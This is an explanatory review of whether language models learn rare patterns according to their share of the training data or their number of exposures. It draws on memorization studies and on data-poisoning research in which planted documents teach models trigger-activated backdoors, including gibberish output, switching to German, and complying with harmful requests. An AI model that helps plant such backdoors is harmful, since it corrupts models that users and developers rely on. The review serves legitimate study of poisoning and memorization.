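# Share of the loss or number of exposures: what decides whether a large neural network learns a rare pattern

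## What are the two claims, and how can they be compared?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It learns from a training corpus that can run to trillions of words, in which a few things appear very often and most appear rarely. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted country names in the corpus used to train OLMo 2, a family of open models, and found 441 million occurrences of "China" and 6.8 million of "Luxembourg". A village, a minor chess player or a phone number that somebody posted once appears far less often than even Luxembourg.

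Researchers disagree about whether a model's learning of a rare pattern depends on the pattern's share of the training data or on the number of times it appears during training, regardless of how much other data there is. These two explanations can't be told apart within a single corpus, but they predict different results as the corpus grows. Suppose a password leaked onto fifty web pages. If share matters, adding unrelated text to the training data makes the model less likely to learn the password, whereas if only the number of appearances matters, the added text makes no difference.

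### How a model learns from text

A language model's basic task is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from under a billion to many trillions, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of repeating this one task. The model predicts the next token of some text, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make the true token more probable.

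The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01, and zero at 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of these losses over many tokens (see the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models*). The expected loss is that average over the whole training distribution, so each pattern counts in proportion to how often it occurs and how much error it causes.

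To lower the loss, the algorithm has to know which way to move each parameter. The gradient supplies this. It is a list with one slope per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The chapter *Logistic Regression* compares the procedure to a hiker in a canyon who looks around for the steepest way down and walks that way. One step is an update:

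new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step, and engineers commonly lower it in the course of a run.

Computing the gradient over an entire corpus for every step would take far too long, so each update uses a batch, a sample that is small relative to the corpus. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports batches of 512 sequences with 8,192 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. Pretraining went through 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 million updates, and the learning rate peaked at 0.0003.

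### Share, exposure count and dilution

A pattern can be anything that recurs in the training data, such as a sentence, a fact, or a rule that links one kind of input to one kind of output. Its share, p, is the fraction of training examples that contain it. Its exposure count, n, is the number of examples containing it that the model has processed, so n equals p times the total number of examples processed.

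In the Olmo run, for example, 5.93 trillion tokens fill about 724 million sequences. If 250 of these, scattered at random, contain a certain sentence, the share is about one in 2.9 million. The sentence then appears about once every 5,700 updates, each time in a single sequence in a batch of 512. If the developers doubled the corpus by adding text on other subjects, the count would still be 250, but the share would halve and the average gap between exposures would double. Dilution means adding other data in this way while the number of examples carrying the pattern stays fixed.

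### The two claims

The share claim starts from the expected loss. Because that loss is an average over examples, it splits into one term per pattern (assuming, for simplicity, that each example carries just one):

L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + …

Here ℓ is the average loss on the examples that carry the pattern. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) write the loss for a mixture of tasks this way in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. Learning a pattern with a share of one in a million can lower the total loss by at most a millionth of ℓ, so the pattern barely affects the slope of the total loss. The model should therefore learn it late, weakly or never.

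The claim is strictly about a pattern's share of the loss, the product pℓ, in which frequency is only one factor. A rare pattern that the model still predicts badly can have a larger share than a common one it already predicts well. Supporters differ in how strong a claim they make. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They report that below a critical share, a small model memorized almost none of the biographies they had inserted, even after some 3,000 exposures to each. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) claim only that a model memorizes a text less well when the same number of copies appears in a larger corpus.

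The count claim is that a model learns a pattern after enough exposures, however much other text it sees in between. Each update on a batch containing the pattern makes the pattern a little more probable, and these gains add up if the updates in between leave most of each gain in place. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) fed invented facts to partly trained models and saw the probability of the facts jump after each exposure. The probability fell again before the next exposure, so we can't assume that most of the gain survives.

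The boldest version of the count claim comes from security research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants texts in the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, including one case where those documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

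Supporters of the count claim accept that training minimizes an average loss, and they too expect rare patterns to be learned late. They predict that learning time rises in inverse proportion to a pattern's share of the examples. If a pattern needs 200 exposures, the model learns it after 2 million examples when it appears in one of every 10,000, and after 20 million when it appears in one of every 100,000. For the share claim to hold, the rarer pattern must take longer than 20 million examples or never be learned.

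### Why ordinary corpora cannot settle it

Much of the evidence that rare things are hard to learn comes from existing corpora. For example, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge (2022)* counted the pretraining documents that mention the same entities as a quiz question and its answer, and found that accuracy rises with the number of documents. This result fits the count claim and the share claim equally well, because the total amount of data within one corpus is fixed, and a fact with ten times the documents also has ten times the share.

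Controlled experiments can have the same problem. Chan and colleagues trained small models on mixtures of web text and worked comparisons of the type "which of these two countries is larger?". Every mixture had 1.1 billion tokens, and the comparisons made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of them. The models learned to compare correctly at 0.1% and 1% but not at 0.01%. The researchers infer a "critical density" of task data from this, but a critical count between 110,000 tokens (0.01% of the mixture) and 1.1 million (0.1%) would give the same result.

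When finished models from different developers are compared, the amount of training data varies, but so do many other things. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels (2026)* reports the lowest memorization rate for the first OLMo generation and gives two possible reasons, its larger corpus and a training method less advanced than that of later generations. It is also hard to tell from an observational study whether a model memorized a sentence because it occurred often or because it was simple, as Wei and colleagues note.

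To compare the claims, an experimenter has to insert the pattern a known number of times, train a model, and then train another with the same insertions and more of the other data. Ideally the two models have the same size. Many experiments break this condition because they follow compute-optimal training, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computation well, in which the data grows in proportion to the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The larger corpus then always comes with a larger model, and larger models memorize after fewer repetitions, a consistent finding in the literature that *FictionalQA (2025)* reviews. Dilution might raise the number of exposures needed while model size lowers it. If the two effects cancelled, the number would stay constant even though the surrounding data mattered.

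Dilution also brings changes that no design can remove, because they come with adding data. The run has more updates, the gaps between exposures widen, and the exposures fall at different points of the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size changes over a run. Any of these changes might be why dilution has an effect.

### A common yardstick

Putting different experiments on one scale takes two more definitions. The required count is the exposure count at which the model first shows the pattern to a stated standard. The exponent β then describes how the required count changes with the total amount of training data, D:

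required count ∝ D^β

If β = 0, the required count is the same in every corpus, and the count claim holds exactly. If β = 1, the required count grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, so the required share is constant and the share claim holds. If β is between 0 and 1, diluting the pattern in a larger corpus raises the required count, but less than proportionally.

To compare these cases, suppose a pattern needs 200 exposures in a corpus of 1 million examples, a share of 0.02%. If the corpus grows to 100 million examples, the required count grows by a factor of 100^β.

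| β | Required count in 1 million examples | Required count in 100 million examples | Required share in 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0.0002% |
| 1/2 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.02% |

The exponent also affects whether longer training helps. Suppose the same law holds during a run, with D as the number of examples seen so far, and take a pattern whose share is 0.01%, half the share required in the small corpus. With β = 0, the model reaches the required 200 exposures after 2 million examples. With β = 1/2, it reaches the requirement after 4 million examples and 400 exposures. With β = 1, it never does, because the requirement is always twice the number of exposures so far. After 100 million examples, for instance, the model has had 10,000 exposures and needs 20,000. Within a single run, β = 1 would therefore look like a critical share of the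 kind that Gu and colleagues describe.

Two measurements are enough to estimate β, which is the logarithm of the ratio of required counts divided by the logarithm of the ratio of corpus sizes. If the invented pattern needed 600 exposures in the larger corpus, β would be log 3 / log 100, or about 0.24. The estimate is more reliable when the corpus sizes are further apart. The two pure claims' predictions differ by a factor of 100 when the corpus grows a hundredfold, but only by a factor of 5 when it grows fivefold, and a coarse choice of test counts can hide that smaller difference.

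β may also vary with conditions. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the training time needed rose linearly with one over the share while the share was high, roughly as it would if the number of exposures needed were constant. At lower shares, it rose much faster.

### What counts as learned

The number of exposures required depends on the "stated standard", and researchers use at least three. The easiest to meet is lower loss, which means the model assigns the pattern a higher probability than it would have without the exposures. Verbatim recall is stricter, because the model has to continue a text word for word from its beginning. The third standard is that the model learns a rule and applies it to inputs that were not in the training data.

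Different tests of learning can give different answers for the same model. Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. Four copies of a passage were enough to lower the loss significantly, but a test of verbatim recall showed no difference until there were sixteen copies. Chang and colleagues saw a similar ordering after single exposures. The probability of the right answer rose most when the test repeated the training sentence exactly, less when it paraphrased the sentence, and least when the answer required combining several sentences. The gap between exact and paraphrased tests almost disappeared when the training data stated a fact in varied wordings.

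Recall is also hard to interpret because a model may complete a string correctly without having stored it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models (2025)* finds that frequent strings look more memorized than infrequent ones when the test is recall alone. The two are almost equally susceptible to memorization under measures that discount what a model could have predicted anyway.

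Learning a rule is different from memorizing instances. Wei and colleagues also planted questions from standard benchmarks, and on some of these benchmarks a single copy raised accuracy on the planted questions. On other questions from the same benchmarks, the models mostly did no better than models trained without the planted data, and in some cases they did worse. Memorization can look like learning a rule if the test reuses training instances, so Chan and colleagues ran an extra experiment that kept 20% of the country pairs out of the training comparisons.

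This matters for the dispute because the two sides have mostly measured different things. Souly and colleagues tested a very simple rule, which was to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase, whatever the prompt. Gu and colleagues mainly tested recall of facts about invented people, and Wei and colleagues measured loss and recall on a wide range of texts. β could therefore be near 0 for the trigger and well above 0 for the biographies.

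## Why should training on average loss favour common patterns?

Two arguments suggest that training on average loss favours common patterns. The speed argument is that a rare pattern adds little to the slope of the loss, so the model learns it slowly. The end-point argument is that even with unlimited training time, the best compromise between all the data might leave a rare pattern with almost no influence. When worked out in full, the speed argument supports the count claim. The end-point argument supports the share claim, but only for patterns that the rest of the data has some bearing on.

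### How long a rare pattern takes

The simplest way to check the speed argument is to give every pattern a parameter of its own. The expected loss is then

L = p₁ℓ₁(θ₁) + p₂ℓ₂(θ₂) + p₃ℓ₃(θ₃) + …

where θᵢ is the parameter that only pattern i uses. The slope of L along θᵢ is pᵢ times the slope of ℓᵢ, so with a learning rate η each update changes the parameter by

change in θᵢ = −η × pᵢ × slope of ℓᵢ

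If one pattern has a tenth of another's share and the two are otherwise alike, its parameter follows the same path at a tenth of the speed. Reaching a given standard therefore takes

updates needed = c / (η pᵢ)

where c depends on the difficulty of the pattern and the strictness of the standard, but not on the share. So far the share claim looks right. But a batch of B examples contains pᵢB exposures on average, and multiplying by the number of updates gives

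required count = pᵢ × B × c / (η pᵢ) = cB / η

The share has cancelled out. As an example, let each pattern's loss be half the squared distance between its parameter and a target value, and call the pattern learned when the parameter has covered 99% of that distance. Then c is about 4.6. With a learning rate of 1 and batches of 100 examples, the figures are:

| Share of the pattern | Updates needed | Examples processed | Exposures |
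|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 460,000 | 460 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 4.6 million | 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 46 million | 460 |

A batch's gradient is an average over its B examples, so one exposure moves the parameter by η/B times the slope, no matter how many batches have passed since the last exposure. Rarity makes exposures less frequent but doesn't change the effect of each one.

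The expected-loss argument about speed therefore implies β = 0. A model learns a pattern once it has had enough exposures, and the pattern's share determines how long that takes and so the order in which patterns are learned. A model can learn a rare pattern weakly or not at all because training may end before the pattern has had enough exposures. A run of 10 million examples is long enough for the first two patterns in the table, but the third would have only 100 exposures, and its parameter would have covered 63% of the distance. This is consistent with the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found.

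The derivation makes four assumptions, and real training breaks all of them to some degree. The first is that each pattern has its own parameters, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many patterns, so updates for one can help or harm another. The second is that the network doesn't forget a pattern between exposures, but Chang and colleagues saw the probability of invented facts fall after each jump. The third and fourth are that the learning rate and the batch size stay constant, both within a run and between the runs being compared, but developers often change them with scale. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, kept the batch size fixed but halved the peak learning rate, from 0.00063 to 0.00031, between models of 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters. By the formula above, that change alone would double the required count.

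The independence assumption holds exactly in a real, though very simple, language model. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a model that predicts the next word from the current word alone, with a separate row of parameters for each current word. The paper proves that, with a squared-error loss, the curvature along a word's row equals the word's frequency, π. Each update therefore multiplies the remaining error for that word by 1 − ηπ, where η is the learning rate. Word frequencies in text roughly follow Zipf's law, which makes the frequency of the k-th most common word proportional to 1/k, so the thousandth word takes about a thousand times as many updates as the first. For the whole model, the number of updates needed to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. Rare words are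 learned as slowly as the share claim describes, even though the share cancels out of the number of exposures each word needs.

Most language models, however, are trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the step for each parameter by the recent size of its gradients. As a stand-in for Adam, Kunstner and Bach used sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount per update and takes only the direction from the gradient. The number of updates needed then grew with the square root of the vocabulary size, about a hundredfold speed-up over plain gradient descent for vocabularies of the usual size. Experiments in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) show that sign descent and Adam bring similar benefits on rare words and rare image classes.

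Kunstner and Bach computed each gradient over all the data, so a rare word's parameters always had a nonzero gradient. With small batches, a parameter that serves only one rare word has a gradient of exactly zero whenever the word is absent, and sign descent doesn't move it. Each batch that contains the word moves the parameter by one full step, so the required count is c/η. This count is again independent of share, but it no longer depends on batch size. Adam also carries some momentum from one batch to the next, so this is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

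### The quantization model

The view that models learn in order of frequency owes much to Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* proposes that networks learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta reduce the average loss more than others because more predictions depend on them, so an optimally trained network should learn those first. If the k-th most common quantum is used in a fraction of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), a power law, then the average loss falls smoothly as data grows, even though the network learns each quantum suddenly.

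To connect this to the amount of data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a network needs the same number of examples, τ, to learn any quantum. With D training examples, it therefore learns the quanta whose share p is at least τ/D. For training that passes through the data only once, they assumed that the number of updates needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p. Both assumptions are versions of the constant count, so a model that people cite for the importance of frequency assumes β = 0.

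Their main test used 500 artificial subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular bits of a random string contained an odd or even number of ones, and a marker in the input identified the subtask. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the loss on each stayed flat for a while and then dropped. This supports the ordering but is little evidence for the constant threshold, because any β below 1 would produce the same order.

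Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, have since derived the learning time instead of assuming it. In their account a quantum takes about

updates needed = d / (η p s)

where d is how far the parameters still have to move and s is how strongly each relevant example pushes them that way. Multiplying by pB gives a required count of Bd/(ηs). The share cancels as before, but d and s differ from one quantum to the next and change during training. Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network learning to compute x⁸, which is much easier once it can square a number. Other data can therefore lower a pattern's required count by teaching the network something the pattern builds on, so even dilution with apparently unrelated text may not be neutral.

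They tested this on similar odd-or-even tasks. Among 64 tasks of equal complexity, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80. In another test, some tasks were composites built on simpler "parent" tasks. Networks learned the parent tasks first when the composites were only 1.1 times as frequent, but when the composites were 5 times as frequent, networks learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route.

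Minniti and colleagues also compared the slope of the loss against data with α/(1+α), the slope expected if every quantum needs the same number of examples. The fitted slopes differed from this value by 10%, 27% and 14% for three frequency distributions. If the required number grew with exponent β, the slope would be multiplied by 1 − β, so a β of up to about 0.27 could go undetected with deviations of this size. The fits were also sensitive to which part of training they covered.

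*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the 1/p timing. According to the paper, the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. The paper proposes a "Domino" model instead, in which a network starts learning one skill as it finishes another. In this model, the loss falls as fast with training steps as with model size, which seems closer to published results. Networks would then learn rare skills sooner than the 1/p rule predicts, and after fewer exposures than common ones.

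It's uncertain how far this carries over to large language models. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia family of open language models and found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, not just one. Most predictions probably draw on many quanta at once, which would make the sum of independent terms only an approximation. Minniti and colleagues haven't tested their framework on natural language. A shortage of capacity could produce a similar order for a third reason, since the small networks that Huang and colleagues trained learned tasks in order of usefulness as their width grew.

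### Where training ends

The end-point argument sets speed aside. Suppose a model has trained to the optimum on ordinary data, and an experimenter then mixes in a small share ε of other examples and lets training run to its new optimum. How far do the parameters move? Halder and colleagues prove that, for a small enough ε,

new optimum − old optimum ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the inserted examples' loss at the old optimum, so those examples push the parameters in the direction −g. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the ordinary data, and it measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from the old optimum. The formula holds because, at the new optimum, the push from the inserted data exactly offsets the pull of the ordinary data back towards the old optimum. The push is proportional to ε, and the pull is H times the change in the parameters.

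The optimum moves in proportion to the inserted examples' share of the corpus, as the share claim requires. If the corpus and the number of inserted examples both grow tenfold, the optimum stays the same. The harm to the ordinary data is smaller still. Because the loss on that data is flat at its minimum, it rises with the square of the share, so a share of one in a thousand raises it by an amount on the order of one in a million.

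The result holds only if the loss on the ordinary data rises whichever way the parameters move, that is, if all the eigenvalues of H are positive. If that loss is completely flat in some direction, H has no inverse and the formula does not apply.

A single parameter θ is enough to show what happens instead. Let the ordinary data have the loss ½hθ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and let the inserted pattern have the loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. The average loss is then lowest at

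θ = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)h)

With a share of one in a million and a curvature h of 1, the optimum is at about 0.000001, so the pattern has practically no effect. If h is also one in a million, the optimum is at 0.5. If h is zero, the optimum is at 1 for any share above zero, because nothing in the ordinary data opposes the pattern.

Both cases occur in text. The loss-minimizing probability for a continuation is its frequency among texts with the same beginning. If 9,990 documents complete "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra and 10 with Sydney, the best prediction gives Sydney 0.1%. Further documents about Canberra would lower this figure, but a million recipes would not. Now take a trigger phrase that appears only in planted documents and always comes before gibberish. Gibberish then accounts for all the continuations of that phrase, however large the corpus is. So even at the end of training,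 what matters is the pattern's share of the examples that bear on the same prediction, and its share of the whole corpus is beside the point. (A real trigger consists of tokens that the model also handles elsewhere, so the direction may be nearly flat rather than perfectly so.)

Halder and colleagues analyse the transition between the two cases in a regression model where every example informs just one of many parameters. When data is plentiful, each parameter has so many ordinary examples that the inserted ones shift it only in proportion to their share. When data is scarce, each parameter has only a handful of ordinary examples, so a single inserted one can move it a long way. A small share then affects few parameters, but it affects each of those strongly. In one set of simulations, where the researchers tuned the clipping of extreme examples to the share, the harm to ordinary predictions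 was proportional to the share with plentiful data and to roughly its square root with scarce data. Cutting the share by a factor of 100 would reduce the harm 100-fold in the first case and only about 10-fold in the second.

Real training stops before it reaches any optimum, and this turns out to matter for the dispute. Halder and colleagues approximate a late stretch of training by a fixed quadratic loss. Along a direction with curvature λ, a constant push of size εg then moves the parameters by

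movement = εg × (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

where T is the sum of the learning rates over all updates so far. If λT is large, this comes to εg/λ, the end-point result, and share decides. If λT is small, it comes to εgT. With a constant learning rate, T is η times the number of updates, and εT equals ηn/B, where n is the exposure count. The movement along a nearly flat direction is therefore g × ηn/B, which depends on the count and not on the share.

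The two arguments describe different stages of the same process. The number of exposures decides whether the pattern is learned while the ordinary data has had little time to pull the parameter back, and the share of the loss decides it afterwards. A direction with slight but nonzero curvature can go through both stages if the run is long enough, so β might be near 0 over one range of corpus sizes and higher over another. Nearly flat directions don't seem to be rare. Halder and colleagues estimated the curvature of a 168-million-parameter language model after 3 billion tokens and found signs of a heavy tail of such directions.

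They also measured the effect of share directly. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters with various shares of planted conversations, in which an unusual character repeated ten times came before either random characters or a French translation. For each model they compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss, with that of a matching model trained without the planted text. The relative increase Δ on ordinary text was close to a power law:

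Δ ≈ C ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, whereas the smooth end-point theory gives 2. Both a and C also varied with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to the nearly flat directions, but several assumptions behind their explanation still need testing.

This law describes the model's general quality, not whether it learned the planted response. A model could learn the trigger perfectly from a few hundred examples while its perplexity on ordinary text barely changed. The shares were also larger than those in studies of attacks. Each comparison was between models trained on the same number of tokens, so share and count rose together, as in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

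### Changing a pattern's weight in the loss

An engineer can also change a pattern's share of the loss without changing the data, by multiplying the loss on certain examples by a constant. This is called importance weighting, and it is a standard remedy when some classes are rare. If share of the loss determined what a network ends up learning, large weights should have large and lasting effects.

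Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, about as many as when only the random starting point differed (78%). The same happened with a language model that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, but it took over 100 passes, compared with the usual three or four.

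The likely explanation is that these networks could fit every training example, so there was no trade-off between examples for the weights to affect. Once a network classifies everything correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident, and the few examples closest to the boundary between the classes come to dominate the loss. The final boundary then depends on where the examples lie and hardly at all on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) justified this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Byrd and Lipton found that the weights kept some influence under L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters that stops the network from growing ever more confident. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarizes the later literature as showing that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones but can still speed up learning.

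In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones by step 183. With the loss weighted to compensate for rarity, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. They also solved an idealized two-layer network exactly. Its weighted and unweighted versions reach the same solution, and the time it takes to learn a class is inversely proportional to the square root of the class's size, not to the size itself. So the 1/p rule doesn't hold in every simple model, and in this one the rarer class needs fewer exposures than the common one.

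Weighting and dilution affect the required number of exposures differently. In the one-parameter model, giving a pattern a weight w multiplies the push from each exposure by w, so the required count becomes cB/(ηw). Dilution makes exposures less frequent without changing the push from each one. A weight of one half slows learning as much as removing half the examples when time is measured in updates, but only the weight raises the required count. Having fewer examples also provides less information about where a boundary lies. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks' predictions shifted towards the other class, and reweighting the loss did not reverse the shift.

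These experiments apply only partly to language models. Pretraining usually goes through most of its text once or a few times, which corresponds to the early phase in which weights still matter. A language model also cannot fit everything, because the same words are followed by different text in different documents. The comparison is closest for a pattern that nothing else in the corpus contradicts, such as a password or a unique trigger phrase. A model can fit such a pattern without losing accuracy elsewhere, so the pattern's small share of the loss may delay learning but need not prevent it.

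## Do experiments show that count or share decides?

The main experiments on the two sides of the dispute are the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues and the memorization study by Wei and colleagues, both published in October 2025. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. The poisoning experiments set upper limits on β, and most of those limits are high enough to allow some effect of dilution. The memorization experiments show that dilution has an effect, but they do not show that the required count grows in proportion to the corpus.

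### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

The earlier assumption that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. They trained models of several sizes but, as Souly and colleagues point out, gave every model the same number of tokens. A fixed percentage was therefore also a fixed number of documents, so the experiment couldn't show which mattered. The distinction becomes important once the corpus grows with the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model trains on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of those would fill about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used.

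Souly and colleagues instead planted 100, 250 or 500 documents, regardless of the size of the corpus. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the compute-optimal amount of data. To vary the amount of data separately from model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. With eight combinations of model and corpus, three document counts and three random seeds, they trained 72 models. The planted documents were at random positions in the training data, and all were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

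To test whether each model had learned the rule, the researchers had it continue ordinary texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest, a factor of about 22, with no visible loss of effect.

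Results during training also favour the count claim. Models of different sizes began to produce gibberish after seeing similar numbers of planted documents. With 500 documents, the models' results overlapped throughout training, and with 250 they matched somewhat less closely. The results of models trained on half and double the data changed in much the same way during training.

Souly and colleagues then varied the share more widely in a model of fixed size. They took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and resumed its pretraining for 300 updates, this time with examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. These planted examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. At the lowest share, the model had to process 50 times as much data as at the highest to see the same number of planted examples. Its success rate at equal counts was still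 about the same, apart from a modest effect of packing many planted examples into one batch. This is good evidence that other data hinders learning little over a short stretch. But 300 updates are a small part of Pythia's full run of 143,000, so the model had little time to forget anything.

In another test, they varied how much ordinary data came before the planted examples. They took Pythia checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 updates and trained each on a few batches of only planted examples, at the same learning rate. After four batches, all three models had learned the rule well. The fourfold range in earlier training made no visible difference, but there was no ordinary text between the exposures, so the test did not measure the main effect of dilution.

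### The same question in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset, usually to change its behaviour. Because these runs take little compute, experimenters can vary the amount of other data much more than in pretraining while keeping the model fixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, some of which trained it to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The success rate depended mainly on the number of these examples and barely on the size of the dataset.

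They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they taught to switch to German after a trigger. The datasets had 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and the model went through each only once. At all three sizes, the model needed between 50 and 90 planted examples for the trigger to work on more than 80% of test prompts. Ninety planted examples made up 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

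Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula that would fit these results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they arrived at

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the total number of examples and k the number of planted ones. As k grows, the exponent 0.9^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards 1. Solving for a success rate of 80% shows that k has to rise by only about 17% when n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, which corresponds to a β of about 0.03. (With the rounded coefficients, the formula gives required counts of about 32 and 37, well below the observed 50 to 90, so only their ratio is informative.) The formula for the Pythia runs does not contain the size of the dataset at all. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas could fit the same points.

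Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) have since partially replicated this result in *SilentCall*. They varied the numbers of planted and ordinary examples independently over 161 fine-tuning runs, and found that the number of planted examples, not their share, determined whether a model learned a hidden behaviour. No model learned it from fewer than 750 planted examples, and success became common from about 1,000. Near this threshold the outcome depended on the random seed, so any threshold estimated from two or three runs may be unreliable. The amount of ordinary data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

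### Memorization in a larger corpus

Wei and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained a suite of models called Hubble to study how models memorize copyrighted passages, personal details and test questions. In the main experiment, they trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and ran each combination with and without inserted texts.

The design avoids several problems that make ordinary corpora hard to interpret. The researchers decided at random whether a text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the frequent texts were not systematically simpler than the rare ones. They also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the texts they planned to insert. The smaller corpus was the first fifth of the larger one, and both contained the same insertions. Batch size, peak learning rate and the general shape of the learning-rate schedule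 were also the same. In the simple model with separate parameters for each pattern, these conditions imply that learning a text takes the same number of exposures in both corpora.

The main change was the spacing between copies. The run on 100 billion tokens had 48,000 updates and the run on 500 billion had 238,500, so a text with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 updates in the shorter run and once every 14,900 in the longer one.

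At equal numbers of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly all the tasks. These included predicting book and Wikipedia passages (measured by loss), choosing between two paraphrases when the model had seen only one, reconstructing personal details from biographies, and answering planted test questions. Model size can't explain the difference, because both models were the same size. The other inserted texts don't seem to explain it either. Wei and colleagues trained three more models, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the private texts and one with only the test questions, and each memorized its own texts about as well as the model that had received all of them.

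This contradicts the count claim in its exact form but doesn't establish the share claim. The paper's abstract describes memorization risk as "determined by the frequency of sensitive data relative to size of the training corpus". Taken literally, this means β = 1, so a text would need five times as many copies in a corpus five times as large to carry the same risk. The weaker claim that dilution reduces memorization at all requires only that β be above 0.

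The size of the shift between the memorization curves would give a value for β. Successive copy counts in Hubble differ by a factor of four. If the 500-billion-token model needed four times as many copies to reach the same score, a shift of one step, β would be log 4 / log 5, or 0.86. If it needed twice as many, a shift of half a step, β would be 0.43. A β of 1 would shift the curve by slightly more than one step. Wei and colleagues compare the curves but don't calculate the shift, so their conclusion supports a β above 0 for most of the texts but doesn't establish its value.

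Wei and colleagues present their finding as a generalization of earlier work on test-set contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data, which can inflate a model's scores. In *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?* (2025), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues showed that enlarging the training corpus weakens the effect of leaked questions. This is consistent with Hubble's result, though it covers only one of the kinds of text that Wei and colleagues tested.

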